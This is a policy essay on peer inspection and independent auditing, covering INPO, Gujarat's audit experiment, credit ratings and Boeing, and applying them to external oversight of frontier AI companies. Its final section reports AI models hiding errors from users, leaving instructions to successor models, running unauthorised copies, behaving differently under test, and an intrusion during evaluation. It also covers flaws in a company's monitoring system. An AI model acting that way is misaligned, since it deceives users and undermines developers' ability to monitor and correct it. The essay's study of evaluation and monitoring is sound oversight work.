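In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to the government's, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" until the accident made them see that an unsafe operator anywhere threatened them all.

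The Oil Spill Commission, a later presidential commission, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that inspection only and could not work for the utility that ran the plant. The team spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched crews at work and in a simulator, and examined how the plant trained people and corrected its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only to tick boxes.

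INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every grade. In 2011 there were 26 chief executives, and any whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. About 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Other chief executives might lend staff to a struggling plant, since they would share the consequences of an accident there.

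Members also learn from one another's incidents through a private website, where INPO posts useful lessons without naming the plant. INPO now also monitors plants between visits, and managers can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

The grades affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to plants and interruptions to power. It sees the grades at least once a year and charges lower premiums to the best plants. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its cover anyway. No utility had left INPO by the time the Oil Spill Commission reported.

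A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also links reactor owners financially by requiring each of them to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own liability insurance covers. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, a blog post highly critical of the government regulator, Devanney describes the plants as insurers of each other.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had a budget of $99 million in 2010, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. It matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its board consists mainly of chief executives from the industry it oversees. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, calls this an unusual step because the utilities gave INPO authority to pressure them while they supervised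 it. The NRC also carries out its own inspections. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became a symbol of INPO's power. The Oil Spill Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant in 1987, but INPO's own records suggest otherwise. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the utility's board a detailed chronology, which Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded to the NRC.

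In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. The next team came early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Everett and his colleagues reacted defensively. INPO made an extra visit, and Pate met Everett privately in April 1986 after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The NRC was also pressing the company. It issued a critical assessment in June, and its chairman met Everett in November. By then INPO had inspected the plant again and improved its grade to 4.

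Peer pressure had therefore failed for more than two years to fix the plant. The Oil Spill Commission says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom was still running 15 months after the inspection in which it received that rating.

Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the operators' shifts to improve professional standards. The engineers reported bad conduct to the company's managers and, when nothing improved, to the NRC. The agency received the information on 24 March 1987, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) explains that investigators confirmed it before the agency acted. On 31 March the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running, as the other was already down for refuelling.

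Operators had been sleeping on duty, and witnesses said that everyone in the control room was once asleep at the same time. They also described video games and rubber-band fights. Pate's chronology does not mention sleeping until the NRC's order. INPO's teams had noticed weak supervision, but a crew is unlikely to fall asleep in front of visiting inspectors. The General Electric engineers worked beside the operators every day, and an evaluator inside an AI company would have the same advantage over a visitor.

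INPO had more influence once the plant had closed. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan. Pate told a board committee that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that its improvements would probably not last because the company's headquarters had not changed. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what his spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and rated it 5 again. After INPO's team presented further findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised.

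Pate wrote to the board on 11 January 1988 that the company had punished staff at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He supplied a copy for every director and asked the company to show the letter to the NRC's chairman, the plant's co-owners and NEIL. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's report became public. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records the company's announcement on 7 March that Everett would retire.

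The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, mostly for replacement power and changes to the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

The letter probably helped to remove both executives, since the company announced their departures within eight weeks. But when the directors received it, the plant had been idle for nine months and could not reopen until they satisfied the NRC. Similar warnings to the executives had achieved much less while the plant was still making money.

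### What the safety record shows

American nuclear plants have become safer since INPO's early years. The Oil Spill Commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly and that "collective radiation accident rates" had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that performance has improved since 2000, when the agency introduced its current inspection system.

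It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and set up a separate enforcement office. Utilities had a commercial motive to improve, because a plant with fewer emergency shutdowns sells more power. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, credits the operators, INPO and the NRC together, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

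In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with other savings, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC staff member who said that federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the agency, pointed to Japan, where self-inspections overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima meltdown. The cuts will partly test how well INPO works with less federal inspection, though serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little.

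### Davis-Besse and secret ratings

In early 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. A lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the cooling water. The corrosion had been growing for years, while teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visited the plant regularly. Nobody was hurt, but peer inspection had missed, or failed to correct, one of the most serious problems at an American reactor since Three Mile Island.

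The NRC did little better. It had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. Having two overseers provides less protection than it seems to if both are reluctant to interrupt production.

INPO doesn't publish its grades, so people who live near a plant can't find out how it did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Secrecy makes such criticism hard to answer, because outsiders can't check whether the more than 80% of plants that receive a 1 or a 2 deserve those grades.

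INPO's defenders reply that secrecy encourages candour. Executives involved with INPO told Claims Journal (2010) that its criticism works because it is tough but private. Plant managers who expected to see their plant's faults in a newspaper would have reason to hide them, and inspectors might soften a report that could end up in a lawsuit. Pate's letter, which he marked private and confidential, supports this argument because it is far blunter than most official reports.

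But Peach Bottom shows that candour is not enough. The executives heard INPO's criticism in private for three years and stayed in their jobs. They left after the criticism reached the whole board and then the public. Good grades also tend to become public. IBEW, an electrical workers' union, announced that a plant in Arkansas had risen from a 3 to a 1 in two years. An inspection body could keep its interviews and working notes private but publish the overall grade. This would preserve most of the candour and let outsiders see which plants were failing.

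### The offshore industry's version

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill. The Oil Spill Commission concluded that the industry's dangers were only part of the cause. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

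The commission partly blamed the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. API wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. It had spent years opposing a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could easily reach.

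The commission recommended an industry safety institute modelled on INPO to supplement stronger government regulation. The institute would employ its own auditors, borrow experts from companies, and start with the riskiest wells. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. The government could require companies to take part before they drilled in federal waters. Above all, the institute had to be separate from API.

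Instead, the industry formed the Center for Offshore Safety within API in 2011. In 2016, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations Requires Collective* repeated the call for an independent organisation with no lobbying role, and suggested the centre could become one. The report proposed making membership compulsory for every company in the offshore industry, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*.

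The centre's director, Charlie Williams, replied that its members already accounted for much of the industry's spending and working hours, and that other companies could use its tools. However, a company that uses the tools without joining does not have to face its peers after a bad inspection. *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2016) reports that the centre had already carried out several of the recommendations.

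According to Safety+Health, a later National Academies report found that offshore work had become safer since 2010 but found "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture. The centre may have contributed to the improvement, but so may the new federal safety agency and the safety management rule that API had opposed and the government made compulsory after the spill.

The two industries differed in several ways that could explain why peer inspection took hold in only one.

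| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 26 utilities at 66 fixed sites in 2011 | Many operators and contractors, from global companies to small independents |
| Shared fate | Joint insurance and shared liability, as well as a shared reputation | Shared reputation, but a legal cap on most damages |
| Little direct competition | Utilities mostly served their own regions when INPO began | Companies guarded their technology from rivals |
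| Agreed good practice | A small number of familiar designs | New locations and changing technology |
| Strong regulator | The NRC licensed plants and could close them | Before 2010 the regulator relied on API's standards |

The industries could control some of these conditions. Nuclear utilities were less united before Three Mile Island, and INPO helped establish good practice among them. Offshore companies had much less control over the changing geology they drilled, but they chose to put their safety body inside API.

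### Which conditions hold for AI

Few companies build frontier models, so their chief executives could meet in one room. But INPO covers every American plant because running a reactor requires a licence, and developing frontier AI does not. AI companies also change faster than power plants. At the rate OpenAI released notable models in 2025, a company inspected every two years would release about 38 between visits, so an AI body would need something closer to INPO's continuous monitoring.

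Competition is a bigger obstacle. A utility in Georgia lost nothing when an engineer from Ohio saw how it ran its control room, but an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn how to build a better product. Michael Bromwich, the federal official in charge of offshore drilling after the spill, gave a similar warning about INPO-style inspections in that industry. An AI body could reduce the problem by using permanent inspectors who had agreed not to join a rival for some time afterwards. It would have to pay them well, and it would lose one of INPO's main benefits, which is that visiting engineers take useful ideas home.

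There is less agreement on good practice in AI than in nuclear power. Anthropic's tests for biological risk gave ambiguous results, and companies have not agreed what should trigger a pause. But INPO mainly examines how people run a plant, and an AI body could begin with similar operational checks, such as whether a test environment has no internet access, who can copy a model's weights, and what staff do when a model behaves strangely. A visiting engineer might have caught the set-up mistake behind Meta's hacking incident, and a shared incident report might help other companies avoid it.

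AI companies share a reputation, at least after a disaster, but they have no equivalent of NEIL. An insurer could give them a stronger common interest if it saw every inspection report, set premiums by the results, and made the companies share each other's losses. This would work only if the companies needed the insurance. No general American law requires AI companies to insure against a catastrophe, and the largest could cover many losses themselves.

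Offshore drilling shows how low liability weakens this lever. In 2010 the law capped most damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs and cases such as gross negligence. The BP spill that year cost tens of billions. When Congress considered a higher cap, small operators objected that they could not afford the insurance. AI start-ups would probably object too, though a rule limited to frontier developers would spare most of them.

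A strong regulator is the condition that AI is furthest from meeting. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the US government can stop a model, but the country has no agency that licenses frontier developers, keeps inspectors at their offices and decides when a company may resume work. An industry body for AI could still share lessons and embarrass a careless member. But if the member ignored it, as Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO, the body would have no regulator like the NRC to turn to.

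Banking shows the risk of relying on voluntary oversight. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a sharp fall in house prices.

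## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An external auditor is an outside organisation that checks whether a company meets a stated standard. In most industries the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that is too strict can lose its client. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors on these terms from 2028. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where auditors reported far more honestly once someone other than the company chose them, paid them and checked their work.

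### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

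Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants said a report cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that gave a figure paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

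The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly moved about half of them to new rules:

- Random assignment. Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had drawn for it.
- Central payment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
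- Back-checks. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy. In the second year the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

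They averaged the gaps for water and for air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero.

They also sent engineers to plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

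The new rules cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. But auditors under the new rules still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The owners of those plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the study in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have had much less effect if nobody able to impose such penalties had read them.

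Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-randomised evidence that pay for accuracy helped separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, because better-paid auditors could still take bribes if there were no back-checks, and back-checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

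In an example with invented numbers, an auditor expects to earn $10 million in profit from a client over the next few years and would lose all of it by filing a critical report. A second team rechecks one audit in five and catches every false report among those it checks. An auditor that lies therefore has an 80% chance of keeping the $10 million, worth $8 million on average. To deter it, the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed $40 million on top of the lost contract. But if an outside body assigns the auditor and the client cannot dismiss it, the auditor loses no money by being honest, and a far smaller penalty would deter lying, provided that the client doesn't offer a bribe.

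Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors. AI differs in at least two ways. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, while few organisations can assess a frontier model. Auditors can also compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, whereas they must use their own judgement to decide whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. AI is easier to audit in one respect, because a second team can repeat a test on an identical saved copy of a model, while a plant's emissions change from day to day.

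### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, the main American agencies sold ratings to investors. They then began charging issuers, the companies and banks that wanted to sell bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them.

In the 2000s banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could show a deal to several rating agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. An agency that was too strict earned little or nothing from the deal. A few banks also supplied most of the business. When house prices fell, Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, had to downgrade most of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

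The agencies also relied on poor models, so the fees were not the only cause. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the fees contributed. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

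In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which banks had to pay for their work upfront. An agency then lost less money if it gave an unwelcome opinion on a deal, but banks still decided which agencies to approach. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services agencies could sell to issuers they rated. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, but Congress reduced this to a study, and the SEC never set up such a system. Issuers still choose and pay the main agencies, so nobody knows whether assignment would have worked for ratings.

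### Accountants reviewing accountants

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it had set up. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a quarrel over the accounts could have cost it far more than the audit fee.

Under the accounting profession's system for catching bad auditors, each large firm had another firm review its work every three years. The large firms almost always passed one another, and each reviewer knew that a rival would soon review it. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report around the time Enron collapsed. A Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews, but the profession funded the board. In 2000, at the SEC's request, the board planned to examine whether firms were obeying the rules on independence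 from their clients. The profession's trade association refused to pay for the work.

Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The SEC appoints its members. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies, so audit firms can't cut off its funding. The same law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and made a committee of outside directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress did not require it.

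Audits have probably improved as a result. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms in countries that kept its inspectors out. The firms open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail. But the company still pays its auditor, and inspectors continue to find serious faults in many audits. Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspections. KPMG, one of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to examine, and in 2019 agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. In Gujarat the back-checkers arrived unannounced, which made such preparation much harder.

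### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA once appointed these engineers itself and dealt with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and supervised its own.

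Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this, and the agency had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing.

An employee who objects may risk more than an outside auditor does, because the employee could lose a career rather than a single client. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by House of Representatives investigators, 39% of responding employees who did work delegated by the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Delegation was not the only problem, however, because Boeing also misled the FAA's own officials when they were deciding how much training pilots needed.

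Boeing still pays the employees who check its designs on the FAA's behalf, but a 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each of them and prohibits managers from interfering with them. In February 2024 an expert group reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design approval, so it is weak evidence about the new law. The FAA took back the final sign-off on each new MAX from Boeing in 2019 and began returning part of that work in 2025.

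### What an AI auditor could check

The most familiar kind of audit examines a company's controls, such as how it protects model weights. Auditors already do similar work on computer security. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, they can certify that a company has a system for managing AI risks. But a company can have such a system and still set itself easy targets, as with Responsible Care's certificates in the chemical industry.

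An auditor could instead test what a model does, such as whether it helps someone make a weapon or breaks out of a restricted environment. These tests come closest to measuring the danger, but the standards for them are the least mature, partly because experts disagree about what score should count as dangerous.

The auditor could also check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. This gives clearer results, but the company sets the standard it is judged by. An auditor would have caught that Anthropic finished tests three days late. But it would have had no grounds to object when Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, provided the company had followed its procedure for changing the policy.

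The new state laws mostly leave auditing standards for others to develop. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial accounting, where such standards exist. California asks them to use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois lawmakers passed their bill about a year and a half before audits begin, a gap that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as time for the AI safety community to build the expertise the law will require.

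### The Illinois law

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 315 is the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). The White House accord, which is voluntary, also calls for external auditors.

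The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

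The ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result addresses the crudest form of pressure, but a company can still pay this year's auditor in full and hire a more lenient one next year. The audit provisions do not require the company to explain the change, limit how long an auditor may serve, or require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. They also do not expressly bar an auditor from selling the company other services, though a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors filed false reports despite a tenure limit and a certification scheme.

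The auditor must assess whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The act does not require the auditor to run its own tests on a model.

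Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company may redact the copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe and justify the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the audit provisions allow redactions in that version too, so officials might find it hard to tell if a company redacted too much.

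### California's two laws

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and neither requires developers to be audited. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) regulates auditors who check whether a company's controls comply with California law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the state, describe their methods and pay an annual fee. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, but the law doesn't require them to pass an exam to join it.

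The law bars auditors from assessing their own work or taking on a client if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. Auditors also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, was responsible for what is being audited. A draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company the day after finishing a favourable audit.

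Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must list any deficiencies and anything the auditor could not examine. This information would be useful to the public, but the law does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the state.

SB 813 creates another category of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for recognising these organisations, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

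One draft of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defined an independent auditor as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company it assessed. The final criteria dropped the word "financial" and allow payment at market rates as long as it does not depend on the result. The change is understandable because the bill provided no other source of money, but it leaves the central problem that an auditor can still depend financially on the company it assesses.

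The bill's sponsors also reduced what a company could gain from an audit. Early versions would have given a certified developer a defence, or at least a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, if someone sued over harm from its AI. Under the final law, a court may consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. This is safer for the public while standards are immature, since a weak audit could otherwise have protected a careless company, but it also gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

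### Ways to pay for an audit

Members of Congress from both parties have circulated a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, but AI developers would still hire them. Financial auditing has had a similar arrangement since 2002. How well the system worked would depend on whether the government inspected the auditors' work or only their qualifications.

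| Who chooses and pays | Where it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires and pays an outside auditor | Gujarat's old system, credit ratings, Illinois SB 315 | A strict auditor can lose the client |
| The company hires and pays, but a public or independent body inspects the auditor | American accounting since 2002 | The auditor still wants to keep the client |
| The company employs the checkers, and a regulator delegates authority to them | Boeing | Managers control the checkers' careers |
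| The users of the report pay | Credit ratings until about 1970 | People who have not paid can use the results |
| An industry body employs inspectors with members' fees | Nuclear power, through INPO | Members control the budget |
| An outside body assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund | The Gujarat experiment | It needs enough qualified auditors and a trustworthy body to assign them |

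The common fund has the best evidence and would be affordable for frontier AI, where a few very large companies could each pay a compulsory share. The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. With only three or four qualified organisations, random assignment would still stop a company from choosing the most lenient one, but it might be hard to find back-checkers who did not also hope to work for the same companies. The fund could pay universities or government testers to do the back-checks, much as the researchers in Gujarat used engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the study.

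AI companies could try this without a new law. Illinois requires each company to retain an auditor, but its audit provisions don't prevent a company from accepting one chosen at random by an outside body and paying the auditor's fee through a shared fund.

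## What outside evaluators can see inside AI companies

An auditor with no financial tie to an AI company can still miss a problem if the company decides what the auditor sees. Until recently, most outside evaluators saw a model only shortly before its release. In 2026 a few became embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. Since July, OpenAI has agreed to admit evaluators from five organisations, but it limits what they can examine and can keep some of their evidence from the public.

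### Four levels of access

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface. Evaluators need no special agreement with the company to do this, so they can publish what they find. These tests can show that a model gives dangerous advice or does worse on a test than the company claimed. But the company's filters may hide what the model would otherwise do, and the public is already using the model by the time evaluators test it. Evaluators can avoid the filters only by running their own copy of the model, which requires open weights.

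In pre-release testing, evaluators get a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's programme to the launch of GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model, which are copies saved during training, as well as the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar test of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, in which Apollo, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, looked for deception and sabotage. A test like this can reveal a danger in time for the company to delay the launch, but evaluators learn little from it about how the model acquired a behaviour or what earlier versions did inside the company.

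Some evaluators also get internal models and data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could therefore assess each company as a whole, including its unreleased models. But METR had to rely on the companies for much of this information, and it could disclose only the non-public facts they approved.

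An embedded evaluator can follow up a lead, for example by reading a monitoring system's code and then asking an engineer why the system skips some sessions. This is the best way to find out whether staff do what company documents say. The engineers who reported misconduct at Peach Bottom had the same advantage over visiting inspectors.

Working in the company's office does not guarantee an evaluator broad access, however. An on-site evaluator who is allowed to study only one training run could learn less than an outsider with records from all of them.

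### Why Apollo wants to look beyond the final model

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final model is insufficient. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and during that time it could run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

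Apollo's main example is the intrusion at Hugging Face. It happened during an internal evaluation, so testing the finished model would have come too late to prevent it, though it might have shown the same tendency. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. This is evidence that problems arise in training, but not that only outsiders can find them, since OpenAI discovered and published it itself. Apollo also has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work.

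Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that evaluators check four claims about subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
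- The company would detect reasoning that pointed towards it.

Evaluators with pre-release access can test the second claim, at least in part. Testing the first requires training data and a record of what the training rewarded. Testing the third and fourth requires logs of internal use and a close look at the monitors.

The third claim is especially hard to confirm, though a single clear counterexample would disprove it. Suppose one internal session in 100,000 contains an attempt at subversion. An evaluator who reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. The evaluator would have to read about 300,000 transcripts, and recognise every attempt in them, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the company chooses the transcripts, even a very large sample may prove little. An evaluator therefore needs to search the full logs with its own tools, or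 to test the company's monitors well enough to rely on them.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

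METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but they said they had not verified the fixes. They studied the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so their findings may not describe the system that replaced it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system from METR and Redwood, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, METR and Redwood accepted these terms for a pilot, which they said was not meant to make the system fully transparent to the public. They expect more openness in future.

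There was good reason to keep some details private, because a precise description of a flaw could help someone exploit it. The pilot seems to have worked well as a way to improve OpenAI's safeguards, given that two people found several new problems in three weeks. It was much weaker as a way to inform the public, because readers of the summary know that flaws existed but have little evidence to judge how serious they were.

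### OpenAI's four agreements

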